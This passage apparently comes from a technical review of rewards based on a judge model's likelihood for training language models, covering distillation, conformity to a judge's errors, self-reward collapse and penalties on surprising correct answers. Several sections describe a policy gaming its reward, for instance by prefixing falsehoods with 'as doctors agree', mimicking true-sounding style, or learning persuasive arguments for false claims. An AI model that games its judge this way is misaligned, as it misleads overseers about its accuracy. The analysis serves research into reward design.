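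A verdict can also depend on something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave a base Llama model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They then added a line to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, which included verdicts and probes of the model's internal activations. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most of them. On statements by politicians and others, nearly every method sorted the claims more by political leaning than by factual correctness, even when prompted to judge correctness. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions as on arithmetic.

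Canavan and colleagues tested fixed texts, whereas a policy in training can search for any wording that raises the verdict. If a character's agreement raises it, putting "as doctors agree" before a falsehood might too. All the verdicts in the study came without written reasoning. A judge that reasons first might be less affected by such phrases, but it would have to generate text before each verdict.

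### Comparing "true" and "false" prefixes

Hongler and colleagues describe a different way to get at the judge's view, which still scores the statement itself. For a statement s in context c,

$$\Delta(s \mid c) = \log J(s \mid c, \text{"The following statement is true:"}) - \log J(s \mid c, \text{"The following statement is false:"})$$

A simple classifier labels a statement true whenever Δ is positive. Averaging over paraphrases of the prefix, the statement or both could make the result depend less on phrasing.

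By Bayes' rule, Δ equals the log-odds that the label was "true" rather than "false" given the statement, minus the prior log-odds. A rare phrase is rare after both prefixes, so its rarity cancels. Popularity largely cancels too, and may even count against a misconception, because people who list false statements tend to pick ones that others believe. If the sentence about arthritis is 2.5 times as likely after the "false" prefix, it scores −0.92, and if the true answer is three times as likely after the "true" prefix, it scores +1.10, so the true answer correctly ranks higher.

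The difference also handles abstention better than plain likelihood, which gives no threshold for when to guess. "I don't know" should be about equally likely after either prefix, so its score is near zero, above a recognised falsehood and below a recognised truth. With the scores just given, a policy choosing between the two claims gains by guessing only if it has at least a 45% chance of being right.

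Computing the score takes two forward passes and no text generation, so it keeps most of the practical appeal of a likelihood reward. But an obscure falsehood that nobody has denied may score close to zero. A long answer gets one score for all its claims, so the correct sentence about Canberra could partly offset the invented ones. A policy could also raise Δ through style alone, by writing in the style typical of statements that people label true.

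### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues go further and let the model label a whole dataset at once. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true/false labels with a high score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log J(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

where y_i is the label of claim x_i, I counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is how well the model can infer each label from all the others. The search starts from about eight randomly labelled claims and then labels one claim at a time. It keeps a label that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so as not to get stuck. Afterwards the model trains on the labels it has chosen, and its verdicts can serve as a reward.

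This is still a likelihood, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explicitly defines coherence as a joint likelihood of the model's behaviours. But it is the likelihood of the labels, so a sentence gets no reward for being likely itself.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA after training on its own labels, compared with 92.0% using correct labels and 81.9% using labels from GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues also used the method to build a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It did as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

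Marking every popular belief as true would also produce coherent labels, but many would be wrong on TruthfulQA's questions. The score of 90.9% therefore suggests that the labels the model found most predictable followed the truth rather than popularity. Shrivastava and colleagues found a flaw in this test. Its consistency rule came from the answer key, and required answers to the same question to share a label exactly when they shared one in the key. Rome, London and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that isn't a capital, so the rule makes them all true or all false, and recognising one as wrong is enough to label the others. Wen and colleagues report that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without the rule. The surface cues could also have helped, since marking answers that open with *No* as true also makes each label predictable from the others.

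Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the method. On the helpfulness data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and other researchers told them of similar problems. A simpler procedure, which feeds a model's predictions back as examples and removes contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap between plain verdicts and prompts full of correct labels.

All these methods find whichever concept stands out most to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than chance. That failure is harmless, but Shrivastava and colleagues warn of a more serious one, in which a false belief is so widespread and consistent that it stands out more than the truth. Canavan and colleagues add that this failure could go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no answer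 key.

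## Conformity to the judge's beliefs

Prompting for a verdict or comparing "true" and "false" prefixes can only recover an answer that the judge model already has. When the judge is wrong or ignorant, the result is a failure called *conformity*, in which the reward pulls the policy towards the judge's answer even if the policy began with the right one.

A judge that lacks the right answer can do as much damage as one that has the wrong answer, because it still assigns probabilities to possible answers. Suppose a company trains a policy on its internal documents, and a user asks who approves travel expenses. A judge that has had no access to the documents will favour an answer that is common at other companies, such as "your manager". If the right answer is the head of the Lisbon office, the reward makes the policy less likely to give it.

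The overall effect on accuracy depends on where the policy and the judge disagree. Suppose the policy starts out right on 70 of 100 short questions, the judge's most probable answer is right on 80, and their errors are independent. Then both are right on 56 questions, only the judge on 24, only the policy on 14, and neither on 6. If training makes the policy give the judge's answer every time, it gains 24 correct answers and loses 14. Its score rises from 70 to 80, but the total doesn't show the 14 new errors. With a judge that is right on only 60 questions, the same training lowers the score to 60.

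### Learning from a teacher's likelihood

Most of the evidence on conformity comes from *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores them token by token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the reward for each token is

$$r_t = \log T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where T is the teacher and π the student. The first term is a judge-likelihood reward with the teacher as the judge. The second supplies the entropy that a bare judge-likelihood reward lacks, so the ideal student is a copy of the teacher, errors included.

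Distillation often works well. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen team's results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time. In the lab's own run, the score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps.

The lab calls this reward "unhackable", in the sense that a high score always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. That is fair, but the reward doesn't protect against the teacher's own mistakes. Even a teacher that can solve a problem may miss an error in a student's solution. In the lab's example, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The teacher solves the problem correctly and gives low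 probabilities to the phrases that lead to the student's mistake, but it doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it.

### Students that were already better

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired a student model with a weaker teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, while the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored only 51.3% despite having been trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

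A more accurate teacher can also make a student worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used JustRL-1.5B as the student. When the teacher was the student's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the student's performance fell back almost exactly to that checkpoint's level. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher than the student.

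So the calculation with 100 questions is too simple when answers include reasoning, because the policy doesn't necessarily become as accurate as the judge. The teacher never solves the problem and only assigns probabilities to the student's text. Li, Zuo and colleagues infer that these two teachers, which come from the same family, assign nearly the same probabilities. The student learns a way of reasoning but doesn't reach the larger model's higher score.

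In a related experiment, the 7-billion-parameter teacher failed to improve a student, even though its reward separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as that of a teacher that succeeded (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.73). Some of that separation may only reflect how hard the problems were. Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have failed because its signals at different tokens partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

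*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained student models only on problems those models mostly failed. On such problems the student usually makes an early mistake, and the teacher scores the rest of the solution given that mistake. The students came to match the teacher more closely, but their accuracy fell in all eight set-ups. A bug is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same code raised a weaker student's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%.

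The count of eight makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One set-up rewarded accuracy and had no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. The main test had only 30 problems, and the score changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points in three repeats of one set-up. In a separate experiment, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used the teacher's likelihood to choose between rewritten prompts, and found that it correlated at −0.41 with correct answers.

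### Why some errors spread faster than others

A policy picks up some of its judge's errors faster than others. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, an error the students almost never made. After 42 steps of ordinary on-policy distillation, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points. When the students instead trained on tokens drawn from the teacher, it rose by 13 to 23 points.

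Let p be the student's probability of making the error at the point where it can occur, q the teacher's probability, and η the learning rate. In a simplified model, the student's log-odds of making the error change at the rate

$$2\eta\, p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor p appears because the student gets a score only for what it writes. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the rate is 0.008η. Training on the teacher's own tokens gives 2η(q − p), which is about 0.4η, or fifty times as fast. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the model correctly predicts the direction and end point of training, but not its speed.

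A judge-likelihood reward also scores only what the policy writes, so it should have the same weakness. If a policy gives the judge's wrong answer once in a thousand samples, that answer appears in about one of every 125 GRPO groups of eight samples. But this rarity only delays the error. Over 210 steps, three of eight students came to make the teacher's error as often as the teacher did. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Popular misconceptions probably fit this second case, since most policies will have learned them from the same kind of text as the judge.

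The errors can also be hard to notice. In one family of models, the student's outputs looked nearly perfect under greedy decoding, where it always chose its most probable token, but it made the error at the teacher's rate when sampling. Gorbett and Shirazi evaluated their policies with greedy decoding.

The dependence on what a student already does also limits the benefits. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into three smaller students. In all 27 combinations of training method, student size and benchmark, the trained student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. The teacher's likelihood mostly made students more reliable at problems they could already solve some of the time.

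### Rewarding what the judge has learned

A student can surpass its teacher if the reward measures how the teacher changed during its own training. Feng and colleagues compare the teacher after reinforcement learning with the same model before it:

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log T_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log T_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a teacher first assigns a probability of 0.2 to the truth, 0.6 to a misconception and 0.2 to another mistake. Reinforcement learning shifts these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The teacher's likelihood still favours the misconception, but Δ, the change in log-likelihood, is +0.41 for the truth, −0.18 for the misconception and zero for the other mistake. Beliefs that the teacher held equally strongly before and after training cancel out of Δ.

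With this reward, the student that had fallen to about 50% under ordinary distillation rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. Another student rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, although its teacher scored only 51.3%. Under the KL-penalty formula, Δ equals the teacher's training reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. The teacher's training used checked answers, so the information about correctness came from those checks. The method needs both versions of the teacher, and it would not help with a judge that never had such training.

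Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, divide by a reference model in a similar way and give the resulting reward a weight λ. The ideal student is then proportional to

$$T(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

Ordinary distillation has λ = 1. With λ = 1.25, the student moves past the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher. On four sets of competition problems, the teacher averaged 46.0%, an ordinary student 46.5% and the extrapolating student 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher to only 46.9%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable.

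Extrapolation amplifies the teacher's errors as well as its skills. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried λ = 1.4 on a student that already ended 1.3% of its lists early. Its error rate rose by 48.1 points, compared with 19.8 points at λ = 1, and it ended up making the error more than twice as often as its teacher. The reference model was the student's starting point, which rarely made the error, so the error counted as something the teacher had learned.

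### Gorbett and Shirazi's training experiment

Gorbett and Shirazi ran the most direct test of a judge-likelihood reward. They trained policies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback prompts, with a frozen Gemma model as the judge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared pairs of answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over the two raters, with a tie counting as half a win. The tuned relative is a model from the same family with instruction or preference training, and the outside model comes from another developer in most rows.

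| Policy | Trained against untrained | Against its tuned relative, before → after | Against an outside model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4 | 23.0 → 34.0 | 7.0 → 13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0 | 7.2 → 6.5 | 6.5 → 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2 | 4.0 → 9.2 | 5.2 → 9.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B, fine-tuned on examples | 61.4 | 40.8 → 44.0 | 31.0 → 36.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3 | – | 42.2 → 44.2 |
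| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5 | – | 20.2 → 21.7 |

Every trained policy beat its untrained version, but with 805 prompts the standard error can be as large as 1.8 points, so the smallest gain may be chance. The gains also look much smaller against the other opponents. Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71.4% of comparisons with its former self, but its win rate against the outside model rose only from 7.0% to 13.2%. Gorbett and Shirazi write that their reward "matches" preference training on OLMo. The preference-trained model won the direct comparison 56 to 44, although the two did about equally well against the outside model, at 37.6% and 36.2%.

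They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with other judges, and with RENT, an earlier method that rewards the policy for low entropy in its own predictions:

| Source of the reward | Against untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B | Against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.0 |
| RENT | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Judge with random weights | 55.8 | 22.8 |
| The policy's own starting model as judge | 63.0 | 25.2 |
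| The largest judge, gemma-4-E4B-it | 70.0 | 34.0 |

Beating the untrained model can be very weak evidence of improvement, as the second column of numbers shows. With a random judge, the policy did no better against the instruction-tuned model than before training, and with RENT it did worse. Only the large judge produced a clear gain on both measures, which is good evidence that the judge's learned probabilities matter. Larger judges generally did better, though a larger judge from the Qwen family gave no further improvement.

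Preferences like these don't measure correctness, and the design also makes conformity hard to detect. A policy with half a billion parameters will seldom answer a question correctly when a much larger judge gets it wrong, so training has few chances to replace a correct answer with the judge's error. A better test would track the policy's accuracy during training on questions that it initially answers correctly and the judge gets wrong.

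The paper is inconsistent about some important details. It relies on a KL penalty to limit drift towards the judge, but the penalty's weight is zero in the appendix. The judge is gemma-3n-E4B-it in the main text and gemma-3-1b-it in the appendix. Four rows of the first table also use gemma-3-1b-it as the outside model, so if the appendix is right, the policies in those rows won between 9.8% and 44.2% of comparisons with their own judge. The authors write in the limitations section that they did not run RENT, but the paper reports results for it.

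The runs were also short, at about 310 updates (one pass through 5,000 prompts, with 16 prompts per update). Gorbett and Shirazi saw neither drift towards the judge's style nor collapse, but they "did not test long-horizon training where these effects might emerge".

### The policy as its own judge

When the policy judges itself, the judge has no knowledge that the policy lacks. RENT is one reward of this kind. Another is Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) defines this as the average divergence between a uniform distribution U and the policy's next-token distribution:

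$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

A third method, TTRL, samples several answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common one.

Such rewards sharpen the policy's own distribution, so they can still raise accuracy when its likely answers tend to be right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds that, for low-entropy rewards, the starting model must already give good solutions a useful share of its probability.

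*Self-Questioning Language Models* reports gains from a majority-vote reward on questions the model wrote itself. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A control that rewarded only the correct output format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Most of the gain in multiplication therefore came from the vote, but rewarding format alone produced over two thirds of the gain in linear equations.

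Training on majority votes can do harm when the majority is wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on true answers with training on majority votes. With votes, performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. Before the fall, the votes had become less and less accurate, because each wrong vote made the same error more common in the next round. When the experimenters removed the wrong votes, training stayed stable, which is strong evidence that those votes had caused the collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes majority rewards reinforcing errors once the consensus is wrong.

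Taking more samples doesn't fix a wrong majority. If a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is right in 29% of groups of seven samples, but in only 13% of groups of 31. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that using 16 or more samples per prompt made policies collapse sooner with majority-vote and entropy rewards. Training with self-certainty rewards stayed stable at every sample count tested but brought little improvement.

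Majority rewards often work better than the accuracy of the votes would suggest. To explain this, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the reward errors across a batch of prompts have a component in common. Wrong votes on different prompts should largely cancel in the batch average if they push the policy's parameters in unrelated directions, but they add up if they push in the same direction. Averaging is therefore less likely to remove errors that come from a judge's beliefs, since a judge that has learned a false rule will favour the same kind of mistake on every prompt where the rule applies.

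### How independent is a judge from another family?

With a separate judge, a policy can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself, so Gorbett and Shirazi argue that a separate judge avoids these problems. But the judge can still make the same mistakes as the policy.

Gorbett and Jana's earlier study of judge perplexity offers some support for choosing a judge from a different family. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the judge's ability to flag errors was nearly uncorrelated (0.11) with how much more accurate it was than the answering model, and they attribute that ability to the difference in architecture between the two models. Their other results favor a judge from the same family. On trivia questions without a passage, perplexity flagged the errors of a small Llama model with an AUROC of 0.94 when the judge was a larger Llama, and 0.74 when it was a Qwen model of similar size to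 the larger Llama. The Llama judge was also more accurate on these questions (67% against 59%), which may explain the difference. On MMLU, the Llama judge was also slightly better than the Qwen judge at flagging the small Llama's errors (0.82 against 0.79).

Larger studies have found that models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture made errors more alike, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more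 capable models make more similar mistakes.

Independence between the two models' errors also helps less than one might expect. In the example with 100 questions, both models were wrong on 6. If their errors overlapped more, so that both were wrong on 15, only the judge would be right on 15 questions and only the policy on 5. A policy that fully conforms to the judge would still get 80 right. Conforming to the independent judge corrects more of the policy's errors, but it also replaces more of its correct answers with wrong ones.

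Training benefits from the two models' independence only if it combines their probabilities, which a KL penalty can do. Suppose the policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, while an unsure judge gives them 0.3 and 0.7. At β = 1, the right answer ends up with a probability of 0.79. If the policy is unsure and the judge is confident, the judge's preferred answer ends up more likely. This works well if each model is less confident when it is wrong, but it doesn't correct errors that both make with confidence.

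### Judges prefer familiar text

Replacing the likelihood with a rating doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) investigated why GPT-4 rates its own writing too highly. They found that language models gave low-perplexity text higher ratings than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. The models seem to favour their own text because it is familiar. Goel and colleagues found a related bias, in which judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

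This matters for Gorbett and Shirazi's results because their reward makes text more predictable to one language model, Gemma, and two others, GPT-5.2 and Claude, then rated whether the text had improved. If text that is predictable to Gemma is also predictable to the two raters, the trained policies could win comparisons just by sounding more familiar. The raters agreed closely, but they may share this bias. Human raters, or questions with known answers, would settle whether the text improved.

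### Stronger judges, and more of them

A stronger judge should reduce conformity because it has fewer false beliefs, and Gorbett and Shirazi's comparison of judges generally supports this. But *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested four teachers on a student with 1.7 billion parameters, and the best-performing teacher was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones. How well a judge separates right and wrong answers to the same question is therefore probably a better guide than its own benchmark score.

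Li, Zuo and colleagues found that distillation from a mismatched teacher worked considerably better when they first trained the student on 200,000 answers the teacher had written. As a remedy for conformity, however, this training can teach the policy the judge's errors directly. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a student that made an error as rarely as once in a thousand samples could go on to adopt it.

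Using several judges is more promising when their errors differ. Suppose one judge gives the truth a probability of 0.3, a misconception 0.6 and another mistake 0.1, while a second judge gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Neither ranks the truth first, but the average log-likelihood is −1.20 for the truth and −1.41 for each of the errors, so a reward that averages the two judges favours the truth. If both judges ranked the same misconception above the truth, the average would too. Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that this will often happen when someone simply picks the most accurate models available. It would be better to choose judges that are reasonably accurate and seldom give the same wrong answer.

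## Penalising surprising correct answers

Averaging several judges can keep a correct answer from getting a low reward only if some of them assign it a reasonably high probability. For some correct answers, none do, because little in the judges' training text supports the answer. This can happen even with an excellent judge whose probabilities match how often claims are true.

A correct answer can have high surprisal because it contradicts what most informed people believe, or because it is too new to appear in the training text. It may also be less common than other correct answers. For example, people asked to name a mammal that lays eggs write "platypus" far more often than "echidna". Some correct answers are oddly worded, which lowers the reward even when the judge assigns the claim itself a high probability.

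The last two cases do limited damage. A policy can reword an odd sentence, and a policy that always answers "platypus" loses variety but stays accurate. New answers and unpopular ones are a harder problem, because it is reasonable for the judge to assign them a low likelihood.

### The case for distrust

Suppose a judge's claim probabilities are calibrated, and it rates 100 answers at 2% each. About two of them will be right, so someone with only the judge's information would make the fewest mistakes by rejecting all 100. Training that moves a policy from these answers to ones the judge rates at 98% should make the policy more accurate.

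The history of mathematics supports this. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) quotes a friend who recalls years of crackpot "solutions" to the Millennium Problems, a famous list of prize problems. Someone who dismissed such announcements unread was nearly always right. Even very strong models fail at most hard problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before its large release of mathematical results in October 2026. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release covered 372 of them, about 9%, and 63% of those were full solutions.

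So the defence is right about the number of errors. But errors differ in cost, and right answers differ in value. If a right answer is worth v and a wrong one costs w, accepting an answer rated at 2% pays off when

$$0.02\,v > 0.98\,w, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad v > 49\,w$$

For a question about train times, v is far smaller than that. For a new algorithm, it may be that large, especially if readers can check the answer before relying on it. The two right answers may well be the most valuable that the policy ever writes, since a new answer adds little when the expected one is correct. But they get the same low reward as the other 98. Hongler and Emil describe a similar ambiguity when they suggest using likelihoods to find anomalies. If a small edit makes a text much more plausible, the passage it changed may have been a mistake, or it may have been the interesting part of the text.

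The 2% also depends on what the judge has to go on. Suppose a capable policy makes a surprising claim in 80% of the cases where it is true, and in 1% of the cases where it is false. Among claims that the judge rates at 2%, the ones this policy makes are then right with probability

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.62$$

The rating is fair for such claims in general but far too low for this policy's claims, because the judge doesn't take into account that a capable policy wrote the text. A KL penalty keeps some of that evidence, though often not enough. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.9 on the surprising truth and 0.1 on the expected falsehood, the truth's probability falls to 0.16 with β = 1 and to 0.004 with β = 0.5. The defence is therefore strongest when the policy is weaker than the judge, and weakest when the policy has worked out something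 the judge could not.

Calibration over a whole dataset also doesn't guarantee calibration on questions like these. Take the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest ω for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω steps. Aaronson often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that ω = 2, but he was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for or against that value. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that ω is 9/4, which would contradict the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes barely longer than writing them down (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). A judge trained on what those colleagues wrote would have learned their confidence along with the conjecture.

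Expert opinion was right about other problems in the October release. Aaronson says in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that nobody seriously doubted that L = BPL, the statement that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. By contrast, a result on building quantum operations from a classical oracle was the opposite of what most researchers expected. These results would make a useful test of calibration. Someone could compute the claim probabilities that a judge trained on earlier text gives each statement and its negation, then count how often the one it rated more probable turned out to be true. The problems AI has solved aren't a random sample, but there are enough of them to show whether claims rated at 2% are true roughly 2% of the time.

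### A multiplication algorithm that few expected

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes on the order of n² steps. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do better. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved him wrong within a week. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen later got close to n log n steps and, according to UNSW's *David Harvey* (2019), conjectured that this was the best possible bound. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached it in 2019 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

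There was also some evidence that nobody could go below n log n. cp4space's *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* describes a proof that multiplication circuits need on the order of n log n gates if a conjecture about sending data through networks holds. So in the summer of 2026, a well-informed person would have said that n log n was probably the limit.

OpenAI's October release contains an algorithm that runs faster than the conjectured limit of n log n. Aaronson gives its running time as n (log n)^0.9999999999999, where the number of 9s is approximate. With the same constants as an n log n algorithm, it would save less than one part in a trillion even for a number with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ digits. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are too large for it to matter at any practical size. It still refutes the conjecture, because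 even a tiny saving is enough to do so.

The fast Fourier transform (FFT), the standard algorithm for breaking a signal into frequencies, takes about N log N operations for N samples. In November, OpenAI proved that the minimum in the usual circuit model is about N times the square root of log N. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the proof-checking program Lean accepts the proof that this many operations suffice and that fewer do not. An outside blogger rebuilt the formal proof within a day, and Lean correctly rejected a version of the theorem he had deliberately altered. Earlier proofs that N log N operations were necessary held only under restrictions, such as a limit on the size of the constants in the circuit. Anyone who summarised those proofs without the restrictions would have written that the FFT is optimal, and a judge model would have learned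 from that claim too.

Nobody has reported using a judge-likelihood reward to find either result, so what follows is a thought experiment. Take a judge trained on text from before October 2026 and ask whether integers can be multiplied in fewer than on the order of n log n steps. Some made-up likelihoods for three short answers:

| Answer | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Relative to the group average |
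|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows, but probably not." | 0.75 | −0.29 | +1.60 |
| "No." | 0.23 | −1.47 | +0.42 |
| "Yes." | 0.02 | −3.91 | −2.02 |

Of these answers, a GRPO update makes only the right one less probable. "Nobody knows, but probably not" was the best available answer until October, so it was reasonable for the judge to favour it then, but a frozen judge keeps rewarding it afterwards. A judge trained a year later will have many descriptions of the algorithm in its training data and will probably rank "Yes" first. The penalty is therefore heaviest while few people know the answer, which is when a policy that gives it would be most useful.

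### Does a proof make its conclusion expected?

A policy doesn't have to state the claim bare. It can give the proof first, and after a long proof the sentence announcing the theorem should surprise nobody. This is true, but the reward usually covers the proof as well. If p is the proof and c the sentence that states the claim,

$$\log J(p, c \mid x) = \log J(p \mid x) + \log J(c \mid x, p)$$

Suppose the proof has 20,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and the claim has 20 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −60 without the proof and −4 after it. The proof makes the claim far more likely under the judge model, but with a summed reward the whole answer now scores −20,004, about 20,000 lower than "Nobody knows, but probably not". With an averaged reward, changing the claim's score from −4 to −60 lowers the average by only 0.003. The averaged reward therefore barely penalises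 a surprising claim, whether true or false, and mostly reflects how predictable the proof's prose is.

The prose of AI-generated proofs can be very unpredictable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. When she read OpenAI's proof of it, she wrote to Aaronson that "it feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She found a bizarre new construction, irrelevant citations and key claims scattered over the paper. Lean accepts the proof, but a judge model would probably still give much of its text a low likelihood.

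Someone could instead reward only the second term, log J(c | x, p), so that the policy pays nothing for the surprisal of its argument. Whether this favours the truth depends on how often a false claim comes with an argument that makes it look expected. Suppose the judge first rates a claim at 2%, and 90% of true claims come with a convincing argument:

| Share of false claims with an equally convincing argument | Probability that a convincingly argued claim is true |
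|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Karatsuba's argument belongs near the bottom of the table. To multiply 12 by 34, write the numbers as 10a + b and 10c + d. The product is 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd, which seems to need four multiplications. But

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd$$

so three are enough, because ac and bd are already there. With the example's digits, 3 × 7 − 3 − 8 = 10, and the product is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Applying the trick again to the halves of larger numbers cuts the multiplications for two four-digit numbers from 16 to 9, and the saving grows with length. A judge trained on text from before 1960 might have given the conclusion almost no probability, but each line is ordinary algebra, and a slip in any of them would have had a noticeably lower likelihood. Conditioning on reasoning helps when the judge's probabilities separate valid steps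 from invalid ones in this way. It helps much less with an argument whose steps are all unfamiliar.

Fluent bad reasoning can raise the likelihood that the judge assigns to a conclusion as much as a proof can, because in both cases the theorem is what usually follows "therefore". On school mathematics, having the judge solve the problem itself avoided this error, but that doesn't help when the judge can't derive the result.

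Training also makes the problem worse. If a policy gets a higher reward for making its conclusions look expected, it will learn the kinds of argument that do that, and a larger share of false claims will come with convincing arguments. A reward that starts in the third row of the table can end in the first. Scoring the steps as well as the conclusion limits this somewhat, because glaring errors then lower the reward, but it also brings back the penalty for an unfamiliar proof.

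### Rare proofs that pass the check

A policy can neglect its own unlikely answers even when the reward contains no likelihood. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 2024 theorem-proving model, on 9,600 theorems. The model made 32 attempts at each theorem, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. They then measured pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds, on 200 other theorems. Training clearly raised pass@N for N up to 16, but lowered it for large N, up to 512.

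To see why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs for the first 800 training problems by their probability under the original model, then checked which had become more probable by the end of training. The most likely proofs usually had, while the least likely almost never had. They call this *rank bias*, and they reproduced it in a small artificial task with 128 possible actions. GRPO's formula doesn't itself favour likely answers, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the formula into changes in the network's weights.

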